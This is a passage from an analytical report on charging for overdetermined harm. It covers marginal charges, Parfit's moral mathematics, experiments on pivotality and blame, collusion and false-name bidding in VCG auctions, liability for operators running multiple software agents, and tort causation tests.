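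H × (probability that exactly T − 1 of the other n − 1 agents act).

If each of the others acts independently with probability q, this becomes

H × (n − 1)! / ((T − 1)! (n − T)!) × q^(T − 1) × (1 − q)^(n − T).

The fraction is the number of different groups of T − 1 agents that could act, and the rest is the probability that one particular group acts while everyone else refrains. The results below are for a harm of 1,000, ten agents and a threshold of three (own calculations).

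| Probability that each other agent acts | Expected marginal charge for acting |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 302 |
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 |

The expected charge is highest, at about 306, when each of the other nine agents acts with probability 2/9, because on average two of them then act. It falls when fewer act because the harm is unlikely to happen. It also falls when most of them act, because the harm is then almost certain and no single agent could prevent it, as in the four-agent graph test once more than one agent had to change.

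Total charges can exceed the harm as well as fall short of it. If each of the ten agents acts with probability 0.2, the expected harm is 322 and expected charges total 604, because three agents owe 1,000 each whenever exactly three have acted. If each acts with probability 0.9, the expected harm is almost 1,000 and expected charges total about 0.03 (own calculations).

Suppose acting is worth 50 to each agent. It is efficient for two agents to act, since they gain 100 and do no harm. This is one kind of equilibrium, because a third agent would owe 1,000 for joining. In the other kind, all ten act, for a total of 500 − 1,000 = −500, and nobody pays because the harm would occur without any one of them. An agent will act if it thinks each of the others acts with probability above about 0.53, or below about 0.04, where its own act is probably harmless (own calculations). The charge deters agents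 whose estimates fall between these values, where one more act could plausibly make the difference.

### Imperfect detection

Authorities often catch only some of the agents that cause a harm. A standard correction is to divide the charge by the probability of detection. If the authority catches one offender in four, it charges that offender four times as much, which keeps the expected charge the same. This works for an agent that acts alone, but it has no effect on an agent whose marginal charge is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

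The result changes if the authority overlooks an agent it didn't catch and treats it as absent. Suppose both agents act in the two-agent game, and the authority detects each of them independently with probability d. If it detects A but not B, it concludes that A caused the harm alone and charges A 100. If it detects both, it recognizes that neither made a difference and charges nothing. A's expected charge is therefore

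d × (1 − d) × 100.

| Probability of detection | Expected charge if both act | Expected charge if one acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

When both agents act, the expected charge is never more than 25, so it never outweighs a gain of 30. With perfect detection, the charge is zero. Raising the probability of detection deters a lone actor more, but above 0.5 it deters a pair less (own calculations).

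If the authority also divides its charges by the detection probability d, each agent's expected charge when both act becomes 100 × (1 − d), which exceeds 30 when d is below 0.7. At d = 0.5, each agent expects to pay 50, the same as its equal share. Two errors, missing one culprit and blaming the other for all the harm, would then happen to deter both agents. It would be unwise to rely on this, because with ten agents, each able to cause the harm alone, an agent is charged only if the authority detects it and misses the other nine. At d = 0.5, each agent's expected charge would be about 0.1, or 0.2 after dividing by d (own calculations).

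If the authority catches only one agent, that agent can also reduce its charge from 100 to zero by proving that the other agent acted too. The other agent then owes nothing either.

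## How do people judge and behave when no one is pivotal?

Neither arsonist owes a marginal charge, yet it seems clear that both did something wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that the harm a person does is the difference their act makes, but that an act can be wrong even if that difference is zero.

### Why Parfit rejects shares

Suppose a hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Five people could go, but the fifth could instead save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go and each gets credit for an equal share, each has saved 20 lives. Dividing credit this way implies that the fifth person should join the others, because 20 is more than ten. But then the ten people die without any benefit to the miners, whom the other four would have saved anyway.

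Shares can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could instead save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the hundred miners is 25, so counting by shares implies that this person should leave. The fifty are then saved, but the hundred miners die.

Parfit corrects the shares by adding each rescuer's effect on the others' shares. The fifth rescuer gets 20 lives but lowers the other four shares from 25 to 20, for a net of 0. In a group of four, each rescuer gets 25 and raises the other three shares from 0 to 25, for a net of 100. These net figures are the rescuers' marginal contributions. In the group of four they add up to 400 (own calculation), though only a hundred lives are saved. Parfit doesn't object to this, because he holds that each rescuer, together with the others, saves a hundred lives.

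### Two shooters

X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither X nor Y harms the man, as he defines harm, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. That conclusion assumes that only an act's own effects can make it wrong, which Parfit calls the second mistake in moral mathematics. He proposes instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. X and Y together harm the man, since he would have lived if neither had fired.

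So Parfit keeps the marginal measure of harm but no longer uses it as the only test of wrongdoing. On his view, a marginal charge of zero can accurately measure the difference an arsonist made without showing that he is innocent. But Parfit's principle doesn't determine what either arsonist should pay.

He makes a similar point about people stuck in an inferior equilibrium. Someone may have done the best they could, given what others did, and still have failed to do what they ought to have done. This happens if their group could have done better together and they could have persuaded it to. The two polluters who each pay 30 and never talk would fit this description if a conversation would have persuaded them to do better together.

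### Which set counts?

The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit excludes Astaire by counting only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

This rule can distinguish between people who do the same thing. Suppose X has given someone a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it works. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, the smallest group that could have prevented the death is X and Y together, and both act wrongly. Now suppose Y kills only because the victim is about to die and the same act saves somebody else. Without the poison, Y would not have killed the victim, so X alone could have prevented the death, and Parfit thinks Y does the right thing.

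At the salmon pond, the smallest group is the firm that poured in 50 units, because it could have saved the fish by itself. The group excludes the two smaller polluters, so the rule picks out the same firm as the marginal charge. But when three people push a car over a cliff and two would have been enough, any two of them could have saved it by not pushing, so there are three smallest groups, and each leaves one person out. If ten agents act and three are enough to cause the harm, there are 45 smallest groups of eight (own calculations).

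Parfit recognizes that if five people stand on the platform and four are enough, no single smallest group exists, though he wants to say that the five together save the miners. He resolves this by considering what people know or have reason to believe. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. This fills the cart, and a latecomer then adds another pint, so one pint overflows. As a result, no single person has made a difference to how much the men drink. But the first thousand had good reason to think their water would be needed, whereas the latecomer knew that the cart was full. Parfit concludes that nobody has a moral reason to join a group they believe is, or would become, larger than necessary.

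Parfit states this rule only for groups that do good. The same rule for harm would let an arsonist set a fire if he is sure the other arsonist will set one too, which is the excuse Parfit wants to rule out. His separate principle for harmful groups requires that the victims suffer most if every member acts. But when harm is overdetermined, they suffer just as much if one member refrains. Parfit raises this objection himself in a related case, and replies that the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he doesn't give.

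### Why should someone who changes nothing refrain?

The 2004 article *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* discusses two critics of Parfit. Frank Jackson argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have no need to avoid the second mistake. Eggleston agrees with Parfit that it is a mistake, but thinks Parfit is therefore committed to the view that merely taking part can matter morally. That view seems inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. It is unclear why the second shooter should be blamed for merely firing when the fifth rescuer gets no credit for merely standing on the platform. The article defends a reading of the mistake that fits Parfit's wording without making his claim trivially true.

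Parfit tests whether taking part matters by imagining a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that makes the pain of each of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse, and together they cause severe pain. On another day, a single torturer presses his button once, when the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred presses would produce. Many people think this lone torturer does nothing wrong, although his press has the same effect as before. If they are right, the original torturers' acts must be wrong because of what the group does together. Parfit is inclined to think the lone torturer also acts wrongly, but he prefers to argue from what groups do because more people can accept that argument. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that imperceptible effects on many people matter, but considers his three main arguments for this highly questionable.

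Another reply is that people seldom know they will make no difference. Parfit considers a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit each of them, on average, by more than half the burden of voting. An expected marginal charge is calculated the same way.

In the earlier example with ten agents, a threshold of three and a harm of 1,000, an agent who knows nothing about the others and thinks any number of them, from none to all nine, is equally likely to act has a one in ten chance of being pivotal. Its expected marginal harm is therefore 100, the same as its equal share (own calculation). This gives the agent a reason to refrain that doesn't depend on belonging to any set. But the reason disappears if the agent learns that everyone else is acting, and then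 acting is wrong only under something like Parfit's principle.

### Ten euros or a mouse's life

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they expect to make no difference. They offered 124 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and having a healthy young mouse gassed, or receiving nothing and letting the mouse live for about two years. The subjects watched a video of the killing first. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and laboratories usually kill such mice, so the experiment actually saved some of them. Subjects learned this only afterwards.)

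Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each person who chose the money received €10, but all eight mice died if anyone in the group chose it.

In the individual condition, 46.0% chose to kill. In the groups, 58.6% did, even though a pivotal member would be deciding about eight mice instead of one. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but every group contained at least one person who took the money, so every mouse in the group condition died.

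Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple rule. Let c be what the death of the mice would cost a person in guilt, expressed in euros, and let p be the probability that the other seven all refuse. Refusing costs €10 and saves the mice only with probability p, so a person who weighs consequences will kill if

10 ≥ p × c.

Someone with a moral cost of €40 would refuse to kill the same eight mice when deciding alone, but would choose to kill in a group if they thought they had less than a 25% chance of being pivotal (own example). The right-hand side has the same form as an expected marginal charge, with guilt in place of money. Such guilt would fail to deter overdetermined harm for the same reason the charge does.

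After choosing, the subjects estimated the probability that all the others had refused. Consistent with the rule, those who gave higher estimates were much less likely to have killed (a rank correlation of −0.54). But 17.9% of those who were certain they weren't pivotal refused the money. Falk and colleagues take this as evidence that a minority follow a rule against killing, whatever the consequences.

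The correlation doesn't prove that beliefs caused the choices, because a person who is keen to take the money may expect others to be keen too. Falk and colleagues tested a different explanation, that subjects convinced themselves they were powerless in order to excuse what they had done. In a second experiment, 87 uninvolved observers estimated the chance of being pivotal, and their average estimate did not differ significantly from that of the people who had to choose.

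That second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or have the charity receive €15, and in groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled the group's whole €120 donation. The share of people who chose selfishly was 39.7% among those deciding alone and 58.3% in groups. When subjects unexpectedly had to choose again, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among those deciding alone.

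People in the groups greatly overestimated their influence. Given how often others were selfish, the chance that seven random group members would all give up the money was 0.22%, far below what most subjects believed. With experience, their beliefs became somewhat more accurate in the second round, and their behaviour got worse.

In another condition, the eight members chose one after another and could see whether someone had already destroyed the donation. Once someone had, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later gave up their €10. Of those who chose first, 43.3% were selfish in the first round and 76.7% in the second. Most people who started out generous had seen others destroy the donation anyway. Only two of the thirty groups preserved it in each round.

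Falk and colleagues also used the mouse results to estimate what would happen once people had accurate beliefs. In groups of eight, they found only one equilibrium, in which almost everyone who weighs consequences kills. In groups of three, the same estimates allow three equilibria, with 14.0%, 65.6% or 85.5% of people killing. Small groups might therefore settle on much less killing than large ones, but the estimates assume a particular distribution of moral costs and that these costs are unrelated to people's beliefs.

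### Adding a charge to the mouse experiment

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the harm. If the experimenters had charged €20 per mouse killed, someone deciding alone who cared only about money would have refused, since killing the mouse would have cost €20 and earned €10.

Under a marginal charge, a person in a group of eight would owe €160 if they were the only one to kill and nothing otherwise. Killing would pay if they thought the chance of being pivotal was below 6.25%. If 58.6% of people killed, as in the experiment, the true chance would be about 0.2% and the expected charge about 33 cents. But around half of the subjects believed the chance was above 10%, and would therefore expect to owe more than €16. The charge could deter many people at first, because they overestimate their influence, and then lose its effect as they learn.

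Equal shares would work better here. If the people who killed had to split the €160, each would owe at least €20 however many there were, so killing would never pay (own calculations). Real subjects also feel guilt, and the experiments provide no evidence on whether a charge would add to that guilt or replace it.

### Whom people punish

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) studied how victims of a vote assign blame. Three voters, acting in turn, decided by majority how to divide 30 points between themselves and three people without a vote. They could give everyone 5 points, or take 9 each and leave the others 1 each. One of the people without a vote could then pay one point to take up to seven points from the voters, split among them in any way. The 72 people in this role stated beforehand what they would do after every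 possible sequence of votes.

The table gives the average number of points they took from each voter (the totals are own calculations).

| Votes, in order | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 4.21 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 4.04 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | 4.14 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 4.27 |
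| Unequal, equal, equal | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.51 |

Bartling and colleagues call the voter who casts the second vote for the unequal division "pivotal", because that vote decides the outcome. The pivotal voter lost the most on average, 2.12 points, compared with 1.72 for the other voter who helped bring about the result. The difference was clear only when the pivotal voter also voted last.

A marginal charge depends on a different sense of "pivotal", in which a voter is pivotal if changing their vote, with the others fixed, would change the result. The unequal division leaves the three people without a vote 12 points worse off in total. If all three voters choose it, no single vote changes the result, so every marginal charge is zero. If exactly two choose it, either of them could have prevented it, so each owes 12 points. But the total punishment was about 4 points in both cases.

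As a result, a voter who chose the unequal division lost an average of 2.0 points when only two voters chose it and 1.4 when all three did, a fall of 30%. Dividing a fixed punishment among three people instead of two would reduce each person's share by 33%, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would fall by half (own calculations). The punishments therefore look more like shares than like marginal charges, although the limit of seven points may have helped to keep the totals similar. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan proposed in 2013 that people judge someone's responsibility by how close that person came to being pivotal and how important they seemed beforehand.

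The last row of the table fits neither shares nor marginal charges. The equal division won, so there was no harm, but people still took 1.33 points from the voter who had tried to prevent the equal division. They also took 0.86 points from a third voter who chose the unequal division after the other two had decided the outcome. Bartling and colleagues found that a voter's choice alone explained 24% of the variation in punishment, while casting the deciding vote explained 12%.

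Later studies found a larger role for the choice itself. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* (Kraus, 2023) did not reproduce the extra punishment for the deciding voter, and found that punishment depended on how unkind the vote was. It was not an exact replication, because one division was already selected as the default.

Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Blame and praise*, studied groups of five voters. When people could only punish, they took an average of 1.52 points from the deciding voter, and 1.18 and 0.99 from the two who had already voted for the unfair division. When they could also reward, the deciding voter no longer stood out. As in the earlier experiment, how people voted explained more of the punishments and rewards than who cast the deciding vote. But individuals differed. Some hardly punished or rewarded anyone,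 some singled out the deciding voter, and others responded mostly to how each person voted.

Some voters seem to have expected the deciding vote to attract blame. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, 43 voters always chose the unequal division when they voted last and their vote decided the outcome. Nine of them voted for the equal division when they voted second and the first voter had already chosen the unequal one, which left the decision to the third voter. Second voters in that position ended up with more points on average if they voted for the equal division (7.75) than if they decided the outcome by voting for the unequal one (7.10).

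## Can agents escape the charge by acting together or splitting up?

In the mouse experiment, the members of each group of eight made one another's actions redundant without planning to. Agents who expect to be charged for their marginal harm have a reason to plan this redundancy, because an agent isn't charged when someone else's action would produce the same result.

Suppose A and B each value a project at 20, and other people would lose 50 from it. The project should not go ahead, because its total value is 40 − 50 = −10. If A alone reports 60 under the Clarke rule, the reported total is 60 + 20 − 50 = 30 and the project goes ahead. A is pivotal and pays 30 for something worth 20 to it, so the lie costs A 10. If B also reports 60, the project would go ahead even without one of the two reports, because 60 − 50 = 10. Neither agent is pivotal, so neither pays, and each gains 20 (own calculations).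 The planner receives the same reports as in the earlier example, where two supporters truly valued the project at 60.

Truth-telling is a dominant strategy because an agent can't lower its own payment by lying. But if the project goes ahead, A pays 50 minus B's report, or zero if B reports 50 or more, so each agent can lower the other's payment by reporting more. The proof holds B's report fixed while A's varies, so it doesn't cover the case where both change. If both exaggerate and report 40, each pays 10 and gains 10, and both are better off than under the truth whenever each reports more than 30 (own calculations).

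The agreement is also fairly stable. In an ordinary price-fixing cartel, a member can usually profit by undercutting the others, but if A returns to reporting 20, A still gets the project without paying and gains no more than before. B would then owe 30, however, so B has to trust A. If the two can exchange money, only one of them needs to lie. When only A reports 60, A loses 10 and B gains 20, so B could pay A 15 and both would be 5 better off (own calculations).

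### Losing bidders who win for nothing

In auctions, collusion can even turn losers into winners. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a sale of two radio spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would pay $0.5 billion for it. Bidder 1 should win, but if the other two each bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and pay nothing.

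The trick works because losing either licence costs bidder 1 the full $2 billion, and losing the other as well costs it nothing more. If bidder 1 instead valued each licence at $1 billion, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay $1 billion for a licence worth half that to them, and the plan would fail (own calculation).

Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general version for auctions in which every item is unique and bidders may have any additive values. Losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, whatever the bidders' values, if and only if all possible bidders regard the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. If items are substitutes, losing one more item hurts a bidder at least as much when it has already lost others as when it has not. This property of the harm from taking items away is called supermodularity, and it is the same condition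 that ruled out inefficient equilibria for two careless injurers.

Winners can still collude when items are substitutes. In the single-item auction with values of 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6, the second bidder could stay out, and the winner would pay 12 instead of 15 (own calculation). The seller loses money, but the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) analyses this kind of collusion, in which colluders bid either their true value or zero and never win more items than they would honestly. It concludes that collusion substantially degrades the VCG mechanism only when coalitions are large. When harm is overdetermined, however, two liars are enough to do so.

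### Designs that resist collusion

Electricity markets have prompted some of the work on designs that resist collusion, because grid operators buy power from generators that could coordinate their bids. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) gives an example in which two bidders manipulate a VCG auction together and receive $400 each, for a joint profit of $200. According to *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018), the VCG mechanism is guaranteed to resist such coalitions only under restrictive conditions, which power systems generally don't meet because of their constraints. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) measures how close a market is to the supermodular case and derives limits on what colluders can gain, with tighter limits for markets closer to that case.

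One alternative is to choose payments in the "core", so that no group of bidders could do better by making a separate deal with the seller. In the licence example, the outcome isn't in the core because the seller gets nothing from bidders 2 and 3 and would rather sell to bidder 1. But Ausubel and Milgrom show, with a result close to Green and Laffont's, that a mechanism that charges colluders more has to give up truth-telling as a dominant strategy, efficient decisions or the rule that losers pay nothing.

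Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies how much a designer has to give up to prevent collusion when a buyer wants units of a good from several suppliers whose costs are private. If suppliers can pay one another and trade units, the only collusion-proof mechanism is a fixed price per unit, set in advance. No supplier can then influence another's price, so suppliers have no reason to bribe one another.

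If suppliers can't make side deals, the price may depend on how many of them take part. The buyer starts with the highest price on a list and lowers it as suppliers drop out. A group could keep the price up only if a member who ought to leave stayed in and supplied at a loss. But no mechanism that resists joint lies of this kind can guarantee that a given quantity comes from the cheapest suppliers.

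Hagen also mentions that if every agent belongs to a fixed coalition that the designer doesn't know, the designer can make the VCG mechanism resist collusion by asking agents to report their coalitions as well as their values. In the project example, a planner who treated A and B as one agent would charge them 50 for a project worth 40 to them (own calculation), so they would have no reason to lie.

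### One party under several names

An agent that can register under a second, invented name can collude without finding a partner or risking that the partner betrays it. Suppose a single agent values the project at 40. If it reports 60 under its own name, it pays 50 and loses 10. If it registers twice and reports 60 under each name, it pays nothing and gains 40 (own calculations).

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara called this "false-name bidding" in a series of papers on internet auctions from 1999 to 2004. Ausubel and Milgrom illustrate it with the same two licences. One company values a single licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, so it should lose to bidder 1. If the auctioneer can't tell that two names belong to the same bidder, the company can bid $2 billion for one licence under each name and win both for nothing. The substitutes condition rules this out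 too, because a bidder using false names then pays at least as much in total as it would pay for the same items under one name, just as marginal charges add up to at least the total when harm is supermodular.

Real companies may also have a reason to remain separate. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each truly value a licence at $2 billion. They both win and pay nothing. If they merged before the auction, the merged company would pay $2 billion, so a merger is worthwhile only if it creates more than $2 billion of additional value.

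### An operator with five agents

The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose an operator runs five software agents, each of which does enough to cause a harm of 100 by itself. If a court removes them from the calculation one at a time, the harm remains every time and the operator owes nothing. If it removes all five together, the harm disappears and the operator owes 100. The result depends on how the agents' harms combine (own calculations):

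| Effect of the five agents | Charge if assessed one at a time | Charge if removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Each is enough to cause 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each adds 20 | 100 | 100 |
| All five are needed to cause 100 | 500 | 100 |

An operator whose agents are charged separately would therefore prefer many agents when harm is submodular and few when it is supermodular. An operator whose only agent causes a harm of 100 could cut its bill to zero by running a second copy that does the same thing. A copy of a software agent may cost very little.

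Charging the operator for all its agents together removes this incentive. The operator then pays

v(N) − v(N without any of its agents).

As with difference rewards, the operator's result changes by as much as the total does, even if it changes all five agents at once. If each agent earns 15, the operator switches them all off because 75 is less than 100. If each earns 30, it keeps them running, which is efficient because 150 is more than 100. Under separate charges, it would run them in both cases (own calculations).

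This suggests charging whoever makes the decision. If five customers independently hire one agent each, no single customer could have prevented the harm by not hiring one, so each owes nothing. If all five agents use a model whose developer could have prevented the behaviour in every copy, the developer's marginal charge is 100. Grouping agents that answer to different people can weaken their incentive to prevent harm. If a court treated the two factories beside the lake as one polluter and let them split the bill, neither would buy the filter.

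Letting operators declare which agents belong together wouldn't be safe, because an operator would call its agents independent when each alone is enough to cause the harm, and a single system when all are needed. It could also register each agent to a different shell company, which is false-name bidding again. A court could presume common control unless the operator proves otherwise, but this would be hard on operators that really are separate and keep poor records.

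Courts already group people in some cases. Under the American doctrine of concerted action, everyone who takes part in an illegal drag race can be liable for an injury, including spectators and drivers who hit nobody (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021, *Incentivized Torts*). In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and only one hit him. The court held both liable because nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. These doctrines make the group pay, but its members still have to divide the damages among themselves, which creates a separate incentive.

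### Tortfests

Dillbary calls it a "tortfest" when shared liability encourages people to join others in a wrong. In his main example, factories pollute a lake worth 800. Each factory earns 300, and the harm is 800 however many operate. The table compares his equal shares with marginal charges calculated for this report, taking not operating as the baseline.

| Factories operating | Total profit minus harm | Equal share of each | Marginal charge of each |
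|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −500 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | −200 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | 267 | 0 |

With equal shares, operating becomes profitable only once there are three factories, which is also when their combined profits exceed the harm. This is Dillbary's case for diluting liability. Marginal charges disappear with just two factories, which could then operate without paying anything even though the harm exceeds their combined profits by 200.

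Private and social interests match exactly here because the factories earn the same amount. If three factories earned 500, 200 and 200, their combined profits would exceed the harm, but the two earning 200 would not operate if each had to pay 267 (own calculation). The tortfest isn't the best possible outcome, because a filter costing 450 would protect the lake and, with three factories, raise the total from +100 to +450. Dillbary assumes that the factories can't easily agree to share its cost.

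### Does each act only because the others do?

Dillbary and colleagues give a numerical example of Dillbary's 2016 argument that the but-for test still works when several people each do enough to cause the harm. A factory can earn 24 from a harmless product or 35 from one that pollutes. Pollution does 24 of harm however many factories pollute, and the polluters split the liability equally. A lone polluter keeps 35 − 24 = 11 and each of two keeps 35 − 12 = 23, so one or two factories would choose the harmless product. Each of three keeps 35 − 8 = 27, so three would pollute. According to the argument, if any one of the three had not polluted, the other two wouldn't have either and there would have been no harm, so each is a but-for cause of all of it. The same reasoning can make a spectator a but-for cause of harm from a drag race, if the drivers wouldn't have raced without a spectator to share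 the liability.

Lando and Schweizer's objection about simultaneous acts applies here too. Suppose all three factories start production on the same morning. If one had secretly decided not to, the other two would still have started, and each would have kept 23 instead of the 27 it expected. The lake would have been just as polluted (own example).

The argument also works less well for larger groups. If four factories pollute and one drops out, the other three still gain by polluting. Dillbary and colleagues say that each can count as a but-for cause even then, and refer to the 2016 article, which also gives policy reasons for presuming but-for causation in other cases. But presuming causation changes the test, and the claim was that the test needed no change.

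A court that used the argument to set marginal charges would also undermine it. If each of the three factories owed the full 24, it would keep 11 however many others polluted. Other polluters would no longer reduce a factory's bill, so its choice would no longer depend on theirs (own derivation).

Dillbary and colleagues tested the idea on more than 200 people. In each group of five, four people chose at the same time between a harmless activity and a more profitable one that would reduce the fifth person's earnings to zero. In the sessions with liability, those who chose the harmful activity had to compensate the victim in equal shares, so the activity paid off only if at least three people chose it. The subjects also said what they would choose for each possible number of others choosing the harmful activity.

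In the version without a story about factories, very few subjects were willing to do harm alone or with one other person. With two others, 92% were willing, and with three others, 96%. Subjects also rated the harmful activity as fairer when more people took part. When they had to choose without knowing what the others would do, the vast majority chose the harmful activity.

Dillbary and colleagues regard the conditional answers as strong evidence that the but-for test can work for groups. They do show that many people would do harm only if others did too. But when people chose without knowing what others would do, one person's refusal couldn't have changed anybody else's choice, exactly as in the situation Lando and Schweizer describe. The experiment also used equal shares. With the factory numbers, marginal charges would make pollution profitable for just two factories, because each would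 owe nothing and keep 35 (own calculation).

Dillbary's argument is stronger when people make an agreement. If the two arsonists had each promised to light a fire only if the other did, either could have saved the house by refusing. A court could then use refusing to agree as the baseline and charge each of them the full 100, but it would first need proof that they had agreed.

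## Which other charges restore deterrence, and what do they cost?

Courts have often dealt with overdetermined harm where the wrongdoers had no agreement. Their usual test of causation, the but-for test, is a yes-or-no version of the marginal charge. As Robertson describes it in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the court imagines that the defendant had acted just carefully enough, changes nothing else, and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened.

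The baseline is what would have happened with due care. Lando and Schweizer illustrate this with a cricket ground that should have a ten-foot wall but has a nine-foot one. If a ball flies over the wall more than ten feet up and hits someone, the owner owes nothing, because a ten-foot wall wouldn't have stopped it either.

### Merged fires and unused brakes

In a 1920 Minnesota case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & S.S.M. Railway*, a railway carelessly started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Under the but-for test, the railway would owe nothing if the other fire was big enough to do the damage alone. The court instead asked whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage, and made the railway pay in full.

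The first two versions of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, also made the careless party liable in such cases. The third version has a more exact rule in section 27, under which each of several acts counts as a cause if it alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. Ferey and Dehez quote its main illustration, in which two campers each fail to put out a campfire and the merged fires burn down a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, so both campers caused the loss.

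Courts have decided such cases inconsistently. In a 1995 Florida case, a policeman had died wearing a defective bulletproof vest. He had two fatal wounds, one in the chest, which a working vest would have prevented, and one in the abdomen, which the vest did not cover. The appeal court rejected the argument that the vest made no difference, although according to Robertson it ruled for the manufacturer on another ground. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company had rented out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. The court held that the defective brakes had not caused the injury, and its reasoning would have excused the driver as well.

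The legal scholar William Prosser thought the Alabama result badly wrong. He suggested charging each wrongdoer for destroying the victim's claim against the other. If the brakes had worked, the driver's failure to use them would have been a but-for cause, and the victim could have sued the driver for everything. The company's carelessness therefore deprived the victim of a lawsuit worth the full damages. This raises the marginal charge from zero to the whole harm by changing what counts as the loss. Robertson finds little support for the approach among scholars and even less among judges.

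### The NESS test

The main rule in section 27 doesn't cover three people who push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. None of them was necessary, and none could have moved the car alone. The comments on section 27 therefore use an idea that Richard Wright developed as the NESS test. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some group of acts that includes it would have caused the harm, but the same group without it would not. Any two of the three pushes form such a group, so all three are causes.

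Under the Principles of European Tort Law, which Ferey and Dehez also quote, those who probably contributed to the damage are presumed to have caused equal shares of it if it is certain that nobody caused all of it or any particular part.

A New York court faced a larger version of the problem in *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904). Twenty-six mill owners had each put a nominal amount of pollution into a creek, and together they left it stinking and useless. The court held them liable as if they had acted together, since each knew what the others were doing. If it took the waste from twenty mills to ruin the creek, the NESS test gives the same result, because each mill belongs to a group of twenty whose waste would not have been enough without it.

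Robertson objects that the test goes too far. Eight people lean on a car. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over the edge, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. She is a NESS cause because she and any three of the others supply exactly 100%. The Restatement then excuses her under section 36, which exempts trivial contributions. Robertson thinks that no ordinary person would say Harriet did any harm, so she shouldn't count as a cause in the first place. As of 2009, he had found no court decision that used this approach.

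Shapley shares have the same difficulty. Any four of the eight people can move the car, so all eight are interchangeable. Harriet therefore owes one eighth, the same as people who pushed 33 times as hard. If the other seven each supplied 25% of the force needed, her share would drop to zero, because no group would need her help (own calculations).

### The compensation principle

These tests determine who may have to pay. Lando and Schweizer's "compensation principle" addresses how much they must pay for the incentives to be right. The extra harm is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if everyone had taken due care. Under negligence, if those at fault together always pay at least the extra harm, every Nash equilibrium is efficient.

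The proof uses the same inequalities as the one for supermodular harm. In an equilibrium, each careless agent saves at least as much as it pays, so

total savings ≥ total charges ≥ extra harm.

The agents therefore save at least as much as the harm their carelessness added, so the total cost of care and harm is no higher than if everyone took due care. Due care is by definition the combination of actions with the lowest total cost, so the equilibrium must also have the lowest total cost, which makes it efficient.

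Due care by everyone is also an equilibrium, for the reason Shavell gave.

This rule guarantees that the charges total at least the extra harm, as marginal charges did with supermodular harm because of how the harms combined. The proof works for any number of agents, and Lando and Schweizer extend it to victims who can also take precautions. They also prove a partial converse. If the charges in some situation total less than the extra harm, then for some costs of care that situation is an inefficient equilibrium.

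Making up a shortfall in marginal charges restores deterrence only if the money comes from those at fault. Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, suggest that when marginal charges fall short of the harm, the state could make up the difference from a fund that collects the surplus from supermodular cases, where the charges exceed the harm. In the river example, the two polluters would pay 30 each and the fund would add 40. The owner of the fish would get the full 100, but each firm would still pollute, because it would save 49 and pay only 30.

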